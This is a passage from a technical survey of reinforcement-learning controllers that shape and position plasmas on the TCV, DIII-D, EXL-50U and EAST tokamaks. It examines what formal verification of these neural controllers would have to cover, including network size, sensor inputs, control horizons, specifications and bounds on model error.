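Learned policies have driven coils directly on at least three tokamaks. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes policies for TCV that build on the machine's original learned controller from 2022. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested four policies on DIII-D in San Diego. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a compact machine run by the Chinese company ENN.

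In the table, the number of weights and biases follows from the layer sizes, and the number of control steps is the control rate multiplied by the length of the run. A dash marks a missing value.

| Policy | Hidden layers × neurons | Weights and biases | Inputs | Outputs | Control rate | Run | Control steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, original | – | – | 92 measurements, plus targets | 19 voltages | 10 kHz | 1–2 s | 10,000–20,000 | Tracey and colleagues |
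| TCV, follow-up | – | – | 92 measurements, plus targets | 19 voltages | 10 kHz | 1–2 s | 10,000–20,000 | Tracey and colleagues |
| DIII-D, plasma shape | 1 × 256 | 38,700 | 132 | 18 voltage commands | 4 kHz | up to 3 s | up to 12,000 | Subbotin and colleagues |
| EXL-50U, vertical position | 4 × 256 | 198,000 | 1 (2 with an error integral) | 1 voltage | 10 kHz in simulation | 0.2 s | 2,000 at that rate | Xing and colleagues |

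All four are feed-forward networks, so each command depends only on the current inputs. Two teams also tried supplying a record of past errors from outside the network. In simulation, Tracey and colleagues gave a TCV policy the average error in plasma current since the start of the run, which reduced a persistent bias. Xing and colleagues supplied the sum of past errors in vertical position. A proof would have to treat such a running average or sum as one more state.

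The 92 measurements on TCV come from 34 magnetic flux loops, 38 magnetic field probes and the coil currents. The policy also takes its targets as input, including two coordinates for each of 32 points on the desired plasma boundary. The team fixes these targets before the run, so a proof about a single run could treat them as known numbers.

One follow-up policy held a fixed plasma shape on TCV for one second, or 10,000 steps, with an average boundary error of 0.70 cm, compared with 0.35 cm in simulation. A second policy, trained with a stricter reward, did better in simulation (0.18 cm) but worse on TCV (0.86 cm). In a harder task, a policy brought two X-points, where the poloidal magnetic field vanishes, close together. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and control failed 0.58 seconds, or about 5,800 steps, after the policy had taken over. A proof over 500 steps, the longest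 horizon in the ARCH competition, would have covered only the first 0.05 seconds.

The DIII-D policies read magnetic sensors and coil currents, and send commands to the devices that set the coil voltages. Subbotin and colleagues give one set of layer sizes for all four policies, but the number of inputs probably varies because the policies use between 69 and 94 magnetic sensors. The longest run lasted three seconds, three times as long as any training episode. A conventional control loop helped stabilise the plasma's vertical position for part of that run, but control was no worse after the operators switched the loop off.

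That run is weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests. The plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the chamber wall than the policy's target position, partly because the heating was stronger than in the reference discharge used for training. The policy kept the plasma going, but it might well have violated a specification that required a minimum distance from the wall. Later DIII-D policies, trained on a wider range of plasma pressures, generally kept the boundary within 1.5 cm of its target.

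The policies also acted more often on DIII-D than in training. The simulator applied one command per millisecond, while the real control system took a new one every 250 microseconds. A proof would need to use the faster timing because the verification result can depend on it, as with the competition's pendulum.

EXL-50U needs better vertical control. In one series of 251 discharges under conventional control, 95 ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and loss of vertical position caused 77% of these disruptions. The learned policy has run on the machine in more than ten discharges. It takes the plasma's height above or below the midplane as input and sets a voltage between −180 and 180 volts for one coil circuit.

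Xing and colleagues compared this policy with the conventional controller in seven of those discharges, using the 100 milliseconds before and after the switch. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the learned policy used less voltage every time. But in a discharge where the learned policy stayed in control for 200 milliseconds, tracking became visibly worse once the plasma current began to fall. The comparison therefore supports the policy only while the current is roughly steady.

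### Policies that set targets

Other policies leave the fastest corrections to conventional software. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used one on DIII-D to avoid an instability that can end a discharge. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) used another on TCV to choose coil currents for a desired plasma shape. The policy in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) has run only in a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST.

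| Policy | Network | Inputs | Outputs | Control rate | Run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D, avoiding instability | – | 165 | 2 targets: heating power and plasma shape | – | at least 2 s | Seo and colleagues |
| TCV, coil currents | attention block, then 2–4 layers of 128 or 256 neurons | shape description, 4 plasma and field values, a code for the chamber wall | target currents for the coils | – | – | Wang and colleagues |
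| EAST, start-up (**simulation only**) | 2 × 256 neurons, 96,500 weights and biases | 109 | 9 coil-current changes, 1 gas-supply change | 1 kHz | 1.2 s, or 1,200 steps | Adishchev and colleagues |

For the TCV network, the table gives the range of layer sizes the team searched. The rate and run length for EAST come from simulation.

Adishchev and colleagues also cite work on learned magnetic control for the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3. At least one of the studies they list was done in simulation, so the list doesn't show which of these controllers have run on a tokamak.

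The policy that Seo and colleagues tested reads five plasma properties, such as density, temperature and pressure, at 33 points each, which conventional software reconstructs from sensor data. The policy chooses the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma, which describes how D-shaped its cross-section is. DIII-D's existing control system converts these choices into coil currents and separate powers for eight beams.

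In training, each policy earned more reward for higher plasma pressure, as long as a learned model predicted that the risk of instability 25 milliseconds later was below a chosen threshold. On the machine, policies with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma stable until the planned end of the experiment's main phase. The most cautious policy, with a threshold of 0.2, did not. It commanded less beam power as the risk rose, but the power was already at a minimum that the researchers had set separately and had not included in training.

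The TCV network solves a different problem, which is to find coil currents that produce a desired plasma shape. This is the inverse of calculating the shape from the coil currents and conditions inside the plasma, which a solver can do using the Grad-Shafranov equation. That equation describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic forces on it. Wang and colleagues trained the network on solutions from a conventional program so that it could estimate the currents during a discharge. A conventional controller then drives the coils to those currents and handles the plasma's position separately.

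Engineers can check much of this network's work without running a tokamak by comparing its outputs with those of the program it replaces. On unseen examples, half of its errors were below about 18 amperes per coil and 95% were below about 56. The team considers a measurement error of a few tens of amperes acceptable on TCV. In one experiment, the control system, helped by a separate feedback loop, kept the plasma's horizontal position within about 1 mm, while the boundary as a whole was off by about 7 mm.

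A conventional layer can also cause failures. In another TCV experiment, Wang and colleagues tested an automatic early shutdown. The shutdown began as planned, but the plasma current changed so quickly that the machine's protection system falsely detected a disruption. The system then disabled some hardware, which caused a real disruption.

A proof that modelled only the network and the plasma would not reveal this failure or the one on DIII-D. When a policy sets targets, the plant also includes the controllers that follow them, the limits on those controllers' commands and any protection system that can intervene. Engineers have written down the rules for these parts, which helps with verification. But limits and emergency responses can change the system's behaviour abruptly, and a verification tool has to account for each possible case.

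### Speed limits size, but only loosely

A policy running at 10 kHz has at most 100 microseconds per cycle, and one running at 4 kHz has at most 250, including the time to read the sensors and send the commands. Tracey and colleagues kept their TCV policy small for this reason. Reinforcement learning also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward the policy will earn. The critic doesn't run on the machine, so it has no deadline and can be much larger.

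The DIII-D critic reads 552 values, including quantities available in the simulator but not to the policy on the real machine. It has about 142,000 weights and biases, almost four times as many as the policy.

The DIII-D policy needs about 38,400 multiplications per command, or 154 million per second. A network with a billion weights, each used once per command, would need 10 trillion multiplications per second at 10 kHz. Graphics processors reach their highest speeds by working on many inputs at once, but a policy receives one set of measurements at a time and must produce a command before the next set arrives. Tracey and colleagues suggest that a single large model might one day control many kinds of plasma, but they consider it a significant challenge to run such a model fast enough.

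Larger networks in the tables don't always have lower control rates. The EXL-50U policy has five times as many weights and biases as the DIII-D policy and a higher control rate, at least in simulation. This suggests that the DIII-D network could have been larger without missing its deadline, although the control computers may differ. The deadline limits a network's size, but the network can be much smaller than that limit if the task doesn't need a larger one.

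A network that sets targets for another controller has more time to compute each output. Wang and colleagues left the plasma's position to a conventional loop because the position can change faster than their network produces new outputs. This gave them time to run an attention block, a more elaborate component that can read a varying number of points on the desired plasma boundary, in any order.

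None of these policies takes camera images as input. A policy that had to interpret detailed images would probably need a much larger network, closer in size to image classifiers such as VGG-16. Learned policies also fly racing drones, move legged robots and steer stratospheric balloons. Their inputs and deadlines differ from those of a tokamak controller, so their sizes may follow a different pattern.

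### How they compare with verified policies

Network size accounts for surprisingly little of the gap. The DIII-D shape policy has 256 neurons, about half as many as the 500-neuron car policy that three tools verified in the ARCH competition. It has nearly twice as many weights and biases as TORA's ReLU controller, but fewer than the spacecraft docking network, which the tools attempted to verify.

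The number of inputs and outputs is a larger obstacle. The DIII-D policy has 132 inputs and 18 outputs, compared with 12 and 6 for the competition's airplane policy. Halving the range of each DIII-D input once would give 2¹³² boxes, or about 5 × 10³⁹. Many of those boxes would contain combinations of readings that never occur, because the sensors all measure the same plasma. A tool could leave them out only if it had a reliable description of which readings can occur together.

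The difference in control steps is larger still. The DIII-D run of 12,000 steps has 240 times as many steps as the proof for the competition's drone, although the drone's flight lasts longer. Treating the whole run as one calculation would raise the number of neurons from 256 to about 3.1 million. To keep the computed set from growing to more than twice its proper width, each step could add at most about 0.006% of excess, unless the loop shrinks some of that excess. But the plasma changes less during a short step, which makes each step easier to approximate.

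Almost all the difficulty of verifying the EXL-50U controller comes from the system it controls. The network has 198,000 weights and biases, more than nine times as many as TORA's ReLU controller, but in its basic form it maps a single input, the plasma height, to a single voltage. A tool could cut the range of heights into thin slices and bound the voltage closely in each one. As with the two-input TLL networks, size matters little when there are so few inputs. The closed loop is harder to verify because a reachability tool would also have to track the states of the plasma, coils and surrounding metal. The full model of these has 386 states for one discharge, even though the policy takes only one measurement as input.

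### A new policy for each experiment

Many of these policies have a narrow purpose, so a proof about one of them might not be useful for long. On DIII-D, a patch panel determines how the power supplies connect to the coils. This wiring can change between experiments, and each policy works with only one arrangement. Subbotin and colleagues tested their four policies on three arrangements, and could train a new policy in less than a day with 512 processor threads.

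Small changes in the task can also require retraining. Tracey and colleagues took a policy trained for one plasma position and, in simulation, tested it on holding the same shape lower in the chamber. Its reward, out of a maximum of 100, fell from 98.5 to 97.3 for a shift of 2 cm, to 84.7 for 10 cm, and to 33.5 for 20 cm. Dividing the training task into shorter parts sped up the training of new policies, one of which reached a reward of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

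At that pace, verification could take as long as training. Yang and colleagues' stability proof for the lidar drone, a far smaller problem, took 8.9 hours. A team that trains a new policy for each wiring arrangement or plasma shape would have to repeat the proof each time, unless it could reuse parts of an earlier one.

A single policy for many tasks would avoid some of this repetition, but it would have to work over a larger set of conditions. Adishchev and colleagues trained their EAST policy to start a plasma and bring it to any target within a given range. In simulation, they tested it on 1,024 combinations of 11 target values. It formed the required type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end in 58%. For the highest range of plasma currents, it held the plasma to the end in 28% of cases, and the team suspects some of those targets are physically impossible without extra heating.

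A tool that verifies such a policy for every target would have to let the 11 target values vary along with the starting state. The proof would fail over the full range because the simulations already contain counterexamples. A proof over a narrower range might succeed, but engineers would first have to establish which targets the machine can reach.

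## What would a proof about the TCV plasma controller have to cover?

The original learned controller on TCV is a good worked example because its developers published its architecture, its timing, and the noise, delays and plasma conditions they trained it for. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) report in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* how accurately it shaped real plasmas. They offer no proofs, but suggest analysing the nonlinear dynamics in future work to quantify the controller's robustness.

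### The network on the machine

Each experiment had its own policy, but the architecture stayed the same. The 92 measurements include the currents in all 19 control coils and, as a separate input, the difference between the currents in the ohmic coils, whose main job is to drive the plasma current by induction. The policy turns these measurements and the targets into voltages in four stages:

1. A linear layer combines the inputs into 256 numbers.
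2. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of those numbers and divides by their standard deviation. After a learned rescaling, a tanh function squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1.
3. Three layers of 256 neurons apply the ELU activation function, which leaves a positive input z unchanged and turns a negative one into eᶻ − 1.
4. A final linear layer produces the voltage commands.

In training, the final layer outputs the mean and spread of a probability distribution for each command, so that the policy can explore. The machine uses only the mean, which makes the policy deterministic.

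Degrave and colleagues give the training version's size as 266,280 weights and biases. That total fits 226 inputs and 20 commands, one more than the number of coils. Dropping the outputs for the spread leaves

- 226 × 256 + 256 = 58,112 in the first linear layer,
- 2 × 256 = 512 in the normalisation,
- 3 × (256 × 256 + 256) = 197,376 in the ELU layers,
- 20 × (256 + 1) = 5,140 in the final layer,

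or 261,140 in all.

The normalisation and the ELU layers are both awkward for a verifier. An ELU is curved for negative inputs, so unlike a ReLU, it isn't always linear once the sign of its input is fixed. The normalisation divides each number by a standard deviation that depends on all 256, so a tool that bounds the number and the standard deviation separately runs into the dependency problem. Sasaki and colleagues list activation functions for CORA that include ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. CROWN-Reach also accepts custom operations, so it could probably load the network.

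A proof would have to apply to the compiled policy, which runs on a different type of processor from the one used in training and may round differently. TCV's control loop runs at 10 kHz, but signal processing and logging take half of each cycle, leaving 50 microseconds for the policy. The network performs about 260,000 multiplications in that time, or 5.2 billion per second. It is small enough to fit in the processor's cache, and the team tests the timing of every compiled policy before using it.

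### What the experiments measured

A conventional controller forms the plasma and holds it until a preset time, when the policy takes over all 19 coils. In the basic test, the policy took over 0.0872 seconds into the discharge. It held the plasma current at 110 kA, raised it to 150 kA, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 cm, created an X-point and then reduced the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown.

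The next table gives root-mean-square errors. Degrave and colleagues consider 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable aims.

| Experiment | Error in plasma current | Error in boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test, 0.1 to 1.0 s | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Highly elongated plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
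| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

In a sixth experiment, a policy kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for the full 200 milliseconds planned.

These are strong results for policies trained only in simulation, but an average error doesn't rule out brief large ones. A root-mean-square error of 0.75 cm over 0.9 seconds could come from a boundary that was 5 cm off everywhere for 20 milliseconds and perfect the rest of the time. A formal specification would normally limit the error at every moment. Degrave and colleagues also warn that their training gives no guarantee against disruptions, and recommend a fallback controller or an interlock on machines that can't tolerate disruptions.

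### The problem written out

With delays rounded to whole control steps, the closed loop has the form

s(k+1) = F(s(k), v(k), p(k))

y(k) = h(s(k−a), p(k−a)) + n(k)

u(k) = N(y(k), r(k))

v(k) = u(k−b) + c.

Here s is the state, and F gives the plant's motion over 0.1 milliseconds. The function h converts the state into the 92 sensor readings y, which arrive with a delay of a steps and noise n. The policy N combines these readings with the targets r to compute the voltages u, which the power supplies deliver with a delay of b steps and an error c. The vector p contains plasma properties that the model doesn't predict.

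A proof has to show that the specification holds up to some step K, for every starting state in the initial set and every permitted p, n and c.

In the simulator used for training, the state consists mainly of electric currents in the coils, the surrounding metal and the plasma. The simulator computes the plasma's shape from these currents and p. The delays add to the state because the tool must also track recent readings and commands that haven't yet taken effect.

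**The initial set.** Training runs started from an equilibrium reconstructed from an earlier experiment. A proof needs a range of starting states that includes every likely handover from the conventional controller to the neural one, and records of past discharges could supply that range. Reconstructions typically match camera images of the plasma boundary to about 1 cm, so a much narrower range would be hard to justify. The initial set also includes the conventional controller's last few commands before the handover.

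**Plasma properties.** In training for the single-plasma experiments, the simulator drew random values for three plasma properties in each run: electrical resistance, normalised pressure and how strongly the current concentrates near the centre. It hid these values from the policy and kept them constant during the run. On the machine they can change. In the heated experiment, the normalised pressure rose to 1.12 while the policy was in control, so a proof that assumed constant properties wouldn't cover that discharge. A proof that allowed any change at every step would cover it, but would also have to cover jumps that no real plasma could make, and these could cause the proof to fail. Limiting the rate of change would be more realistic, but each property would then become another state variable.

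The team modelled sensor noise as Gaussian, which has no maximum, so a proof could only cover noise up to a chosen cut-off. The 92 sensors, sampled at 10 kHz, produce 920,000 readings per second. With a cut-off at five standard deviations, the noise in a reading would exceed it about once every two seconds. At six standard deviations, this would happen about once every nine minutes, so a proof would cover a one-second run with a probability of about 99.8%. The noise model comes from a steady phase of the plasma and may be less accurate when the plasma is changing quickly.

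The training model gives the power supplies a fixed delay and a voltage error that stays constant through each run. It leaves out a fault that occurs on the real machine. If a coil's current is changing direction and the policy requests too little voltage, the supply can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period. Degrave and colleagues dealt with this by penalising currents near zero in training, and the policy learned to pass through zero with a higher voltage. A proof about the training model would not cover the fault. Adding it would give each of the 19 coils a normal and a stuck mode, for up to 2¹⁹ (524,288) combinations, although few of them may ever occur.

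The developers compile the table of targets into the program, so a proof about one experiment can treat more than half of the 226 inputs as fixed at each step. But the policy responds differently to the same measurements when the targets change, so a proof for one part of the discharge doesn't apply to the next.

### What to prove

The training procedure suggests some specifications, because it stops a simulation under certain conditions. Slides by Felici (2022) give three examples: a current exceeds its limit, the plasma is too far from its target, or the simulator's solver fails to find a solution.

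A limit on coil currents is the easiest of these to write down. The currents are part of the state, so the specification is just an upper and lower bound on each one. But a policy that sustains the plasma current by induction can't stay within these bounds forever, because induction requires a changing current and at least one coil has to keep ramping until it reaches its limit. A proof therefore can't cover the whole discharge with a guarantee that has no time horizon, of the kind stability certificates can give for a hovering drone.

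Vertical position matters most for avoiding disruptions. In the highly elongated plasma, the instability had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kHz, estimated from a linearised version of the simulator. At 1,400 per second, a small uncorrected displacement grows by 15% in each control step and about 1,100-fold in 50 steps. A verification tool's bounds will grow at least this fast if they don't track how the command depends on the displacement. The delays also matter, because in training the policy acted on the previous step's measurements and its command then held for a full step. By the end of that step, an uncorrected displacement would have grown by 32%.

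A limit on shape error would be closest to what the experimenters want, for example that each of the 32 boundary points stays within 2 cm of its target. But the boundary is the outermost closed surface of the magnetic field, so finding it requires solving for the whole field first, rather than reading off a state or applying a simple formula to the states. The boundary can also change abruptly, for instance when an X-point replaces the chamber wall as the feature that limits the plasma. The docking problem in the ARCH competition has remained unsolved even though its nonlinear specification is far simpler.

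The solver failure in Felici's list comes from the software, not the plasma, but it still matters because a proof establishes nothing in regions where the model has no solution. Degrave and colleagues also used rewards and stopping conditions to keep policies away from regions that the simulator represents poorly. The specification for a proof could be that the loop never enters those regions. If the loop starts outside them and the model is accurate everywhere else, proving this within the model is enough, because the real loop would have to depart from the model before entering, while the model is still accurate.

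### Compared with the verified drone

The neural controller for the four-rotor drone in the ARCH competition has 9,347 weights and biases. The first hidden layer has 12 × 64 + 64 = 832, the other two hidden layers together have 2 × (64 × 64 + 64) = 8,320, and the output layer has 64 × 3 + 3 = 195.

| | Drone | TCV policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 192 | 1,024 | 5.3 |
| Weights and biases | 9,347 | 261,140 | 28 |
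| Measurements | 12 | 92 | 7.7 |
| Machine inputs commanded | 3 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Control steps | 50 in total | 10,000 per second | 200 for one second |
| Plant model | 12 equations | simulation program | – |

The count of 1,024 includes the 256 tanh units after the normalisation. It barely exceeds the competition's limit of a thousand neurons, so the number of neurons alone doesn't make the policy too large to verify.

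The number of measurements looks like a bigger obstacle. As a crude estimate, cutting each of the 92 ranges in half would divide the input space into 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷, boxes. A computer checking one billion boxes per second would need about 157 billion years to check them all.

As with the DIII-D policy, many of the boxes would contain combinations of readings that can't occur. The two ohmic coil currents and their difference are a small example. If both currents range from −1 to 1, halving all three ranges gives eight boxes. When one current is positive and the other negative, their signs determine the sign of the difference, so two of the eight boxes are impossible except at their edges. Similar restrictions link most of the 92 readings, though they are harder to write down.

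A closed-loop tool also splits states rather than measurements, and it doesn't have to split all of them. CROWN-Reach got its 1,024 boxes for the drone by cutting three dimensions into eight parts each and a fourth into two (8 × 8 × 8 × 2), leaving the other eight whole. But the figure of 5 × 10²⁷ assumes only one cut per measurement, which might be far too few. The figure therefore rules out splitting every measurement range, but doesn't measure how hard a proof would be.

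The gap in control steps is harder to dismiss. The drone's 50 steps cover five seconds of flight, but the same number covers only five milliseconds of plasma control at TCV. Verifying one second of TCV control in a single calculation would involve about 10 million neurons and 10,000 copies of the plant model. Splitting the proof into short stretches would avoid such a large calculation, but the over-approximation would build up from one stretch to the next.

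The plant model is the first obstacle, because TCV's simulator must re-solve for the plasma's equilibrium at every time step. Given an accurate model with a dozen states and short equations, current tools could at least attempt a few dozen steps with the 1,024-neuron policy. The number of steps would then probably be the main limit.

### Smaller claims that may be provable now

Some useful properties concern only the network. The simplest is a limit on the voltages it can command. After the tanh function, all 256 numbers lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic can push this range through the remaining layers in a single pass and produce a finite limit for each voltage, which would hold for any sensor readings, even if every sensor failed. But the limit might be far above what the power supplies can deliver, and then it would add nothing to their own limits.

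A bound on the effect of noise would be more informative. A tool could take a recorded set of measurements, allow each of the 92 to vary by six standard deviations, and bound how much each voltage can change. This resembles the image problems in VNN-COMP, many of which are far larger. One second of plasma provides 10,000 sets, so at ten seconds per set the calculation would take about 28 hours. The result would show whether noise can cause large swings in voltage at those moments, but not whether the plasma stays in place.

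Existing verification work on fusion networks is more modest. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (Rizqan, Hole and Gretton, 2025) applied the verifier Marabou to a network with three hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. The network estimates the magnetic flux at a point in the plasma, given the plasma's shape, and is not a controller. In one test, Marabou had to find a point with a given flux by varying only the point's two coordinates. This took 4.9 hours on a laptop as a single query. Splitting the range of one coordinate into eight parts cut the time to 45 minutes.

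Marabou was much faster when no points met the search conditions. Rizqan and colleagues searched outside the expected centre of the plasma for points with a flux at least as extreme as at the centre. For elongations from 1 to 3, which the training data covered, they found none, and the searches took two minutes in total. For elongations from 4 to 4.5, outside the training range, they found some. They also had to widen some of the flux limits by 0.001 to allow for rounding. All of these queries had two or three varying inputs, so they are weak evidence of how Marabou would perform with 92.

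The stuck power supplies suggest also checking that the policy requests a large enough voltage to avoid the fault whenever a coil's current is near zero. This simple version of the property is probably false. The policy's output changes continuously with its inputs, so if it requests a positive voltage for some readings in the range and a negative one for others, it must request exactly zero for some reading in between. A workable version would apply only when the current is about to change direction. That depends on earlier steps, so this version would need at least a simple model of the coils.

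Local stability is the most ambitious of these claims. Degrave and colleagues found a natural candidate by accident. When they asked only for a steady position and current, training produced a plasma with low elongation, which has no vertical instability. Around a fixed operating point, engineers can replace the simulator with a linear model. If x is a small deviation from that point, and we ignore noise and delays, then

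x(k+1) = (A + BKC)·x(k).

The matrix A describes how deviations develop on their own, B how voltages affect them and C how they appear in the 92 measurements. K is a 19 × 92 matrix of the policy's slopes at that point. Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of A + BKC has a magnitude below 1. Computing these eigenvalues is routine even with several hundred states, like the 386 in the EXL-50U model.

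The control loop never comes to rest, because the coil that sustains the plasma current keeps ramping. To define an operating point, the analysis would have to treat that slowly changing coil current as constant. Engineers would then have to calculate where the loop settles, since some policies settle slightly away from their targets, and repeat the calculation for different coil currents and plasma properties.

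The eigenvalue test also doesn't establish how small a deviation has to be. To certify a region of a definite size, a tool would have to bound how far the policy and the plant depart from their linear versions across that region. The largest complete Lyapunov proof so far covers eight states. A newer TCV design by Wang and colleagues might make this easier. Its network chooses coil currents for a desired shape and runs on top of a separate fast magnetic controller at 10 kHz. Engineers could analyse the stability of the fast controller on its own, then treat the network's output as a slowly changing target.

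## What can be proved when the plant exists only as a simulator or as data?

The tools in the ARCH competition work from plant equations that fit on a few lines. For a tokamak, engineers have a large simulation program, records of past discharges, or both, and a reachability tool can't compute bounds directly from either. The usual remedy is to verify a simpler model in place of the plant. The proof applies to the real machine only if someone also bounds the model's error.

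### What the TCV simulator calculates

Degrave and colleagues trained the TCV controller on a simulator called FGE, which combines three calculations:

1. Circuit equations give the currents in the coils and the surrounding metal. Each conductor responds to its own voltage and to the voltages that changing currents elsewhere induce in it. FGE treats the resistances as known and constant.
2. The Grad-Shafranov equation gives the plasma's shape and position. It assumes that the plasma is the same all the way round the ring and that the magnetic forces balance its pressure at every moment.
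3. One more circuit equation gives the total plasma current. It treats the whole plasma as a single conductor with one resistance and one inductance.

In a real plasma, pressure and current density vary from the centre to the edge, and these profiles change as heat and current spread. FGE does not model this transport. It represents the profiles as polynomials fitted to the total current and two free parameters, the normalised pressure and a safety factor that controls how strongly the current peaks at the centre. The training runs varied these two parameters and a third plasma property at random, because nobody knows their true values during a discharge.

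Training with random parameters prepares a policy for many plasmas that FGE can represent, but not for one whose profiles fit none of the polynomials. The model also differed between experiments, so a proof about one version wouldn't cover the other. For the two-plasma experiment, the team set the pressure to zero and used an earlier equation for the plasma current, which they later replaced with one that better describes rapid changes.

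The successful experiments on TCV show that FGE is accurate enough to train working policies, but they don't establish how large its error can be.

### Why the solver is hard to enclose

The circuit equations alone would suit existing tools. The Grad-Shafranov equation is harder because the magnetic field determines where the plasma's current flows, and that current produces part of the field. A solver therefore starts from a guess, computes the current it implies, corrects the guess, and repeats until the mismatch is below a tolerance. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of FGE for the EXL-50U tokamak with 12 coil circuits, 544 filaments that represent the surrounding metal, and a grid of 66 by 65 points, which gives 4,290 values for the field alone.

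A reachability tool would need the solution for a whole set of states at once, and repeating the solver's steps with sets can go badly wrong. Suppose a solver has to find y such that 2y = p, and corrects each guess by the rule

new y = y − ½(2y − p).

Any starting guess gives the right answer, y = p/2, after one step. In interval arithmetic, the two appearances of y don't cancel, which is the dependency problem again, so the interval's width doubles at each step and grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten steps. A tool could cancel the terms algebraically in this example, but with thousands of coupled nonlinear unknowns it can cancel only some of them.

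The stopping rule is harder to handle. The number of iterations differs from state to state, and the solver stops near a solution, where a small mismatch doesn't always mean a small error. Some states may have several equilibria, or none. If the wall limits the plasma in some states in the set and an X-point does in others, the tool has to cover both cases.

Mathematicians can prove that a box of candidate values contains a solution without tracing the solver's steps. It must contain one if a continuous update rule maps the box into itself. These methods usually require bounds on a matrix of partial derivatives, which for 4,290 unknowns has about 18 million entries, many of them zero. On TCV, FGE takes five time steps for each command, so one second of control would require 50,000 of these proofs in sequence, each starting from the slightly enlarged box produced by the last.

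### Carrying a proof from a model to a machine

Let f be what the real plant does in one control step, and g the model that a tool can handle. A proof about g carries over to f under three conditions:

- For every state in some region D and every permitted command, f and g differ by at most ε.
- The tool widens its computed set by ε at every step.
- The computed sets never leave D.

If the real state is in the computed set at one step, the next real state is within ε of a state the model can reach, so it lies in the widened set. Engineers can easily overlook the third condition. If they measure ε only during normal operation, they learn nothing about the error in states the machine has never visited.

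The effect of ε over a long horizon depends on the loop. If each step multiplies an existing deviation by a, the total deviation after k steps is at most

ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹).

The one-state plant from the two-neuron example, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.7x(k), shows the range of outcomes. In the table, the model error is assumed to be at most 0.01 per step.

| Calculation | Factor a | Deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
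|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on, tool links u to x | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Deviations neither grow nor shrink | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Policy off | 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |
| Policy on, separate intervals | 1.9 | 6.8 | about 10¹² |

If the feedback is good and the verification tool accounts for it, the deviation never exceeds twice the error of a single step, however long the run. Without feedback, deviations in TCV's highly elongated plasma grow by 15% per control step, so an error of 0.01 mm per step could add up to 7 cm in 50 steps (five milliseconds).

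Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, another verification method, treats the model error as a disturbance. It computes the starting states from which the worst disturbance within given bounds leads to failure (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*). Wider bounds cover more possible errors but leave fewer states that the method can prove safe. The method can be pessimistic because it allows the disturbance to take a new value at every moment, whereas the error of a fixed model is often the same each time the plant returns to the same state.

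### Linear models with a bounded remainder

Near an equilibrium, engineers can write the plant as

x' = Ax + Bu + r(x, u),

where x and u are deviations from the equilibrium and the remainder r is everything that the linear part misses. If H bounds the curvature of the plant throughout a region, r is at most ½H times the squared distance from the equilibrium. Halving the region therefore cuts the error to a quarter. Tools handle the linear part well, so the proof depends mostly on whether H is correct.

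Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use such a remainder close to the equilibrium, where general solvers struggle to prove that a Lyapunov function falls. At a distance d from the equilibrium, the linear part lowers the function at a rate of at least λd², and the remainder can raise it at a rate of at most Kd³. The function therefore falls wherever d is less than λ/K. In a simulated magnet that holds up an iron ball, this argument could cover distances up to 0.062 in scaled units. The solver dReal had left out distances up to 0.04, so the two parts of the proof left no gap between them. However, Hu and colleagues estimated the curvature by taking the largest value at many sampled points. The true maximum could be higher, so this step is not proved.

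On a tokamak, a bound on H would require the second derivatives of the Grad-Shafranov solution over a whole region, which brings back the problem of enclosing the solver. The bound would also cover only the difference between the linear model and the simulator, so the difference between the simulator and the machine would need a separate bound.

In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a linear model instead of the full simulator. Their model treats the plasma as a rigid conductor that can move but can't change its shape or its internal current profile. If the real plasma deforms as it moves, the matrices A and B can be wrong, which adds an error that, unlike r, shrinks only in proportion to the distance from equilibrium.

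The team checked the model by feeding it the coil voltages measured in one real discharge. The model's predictions were close to the measured plasma current and horizontal position, but less accurate for the vertical position and some coil currents. The policy still controlled real plasmas for up to 650 milliseconds. At 1 kHz, that is 650 control steps, more than the longest horizon in the ARCH competition.

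This loop looks like a reasonable target for verification because it has three inputs, six outputs and a linear plant, although the model's state includes the currents in all the surrounding metal. But a conventional controller, rather than the policy, controlled the fast vertical coils, and Guo and colleagues attribute the model's poor vertical predictions to their simplified version of that system. A proof on this model would therefore be weakest for vertical position, the most common cause of disruptions in the series of EXL-50U discharges that Xing and colleagues counted.

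### Neural surrogates

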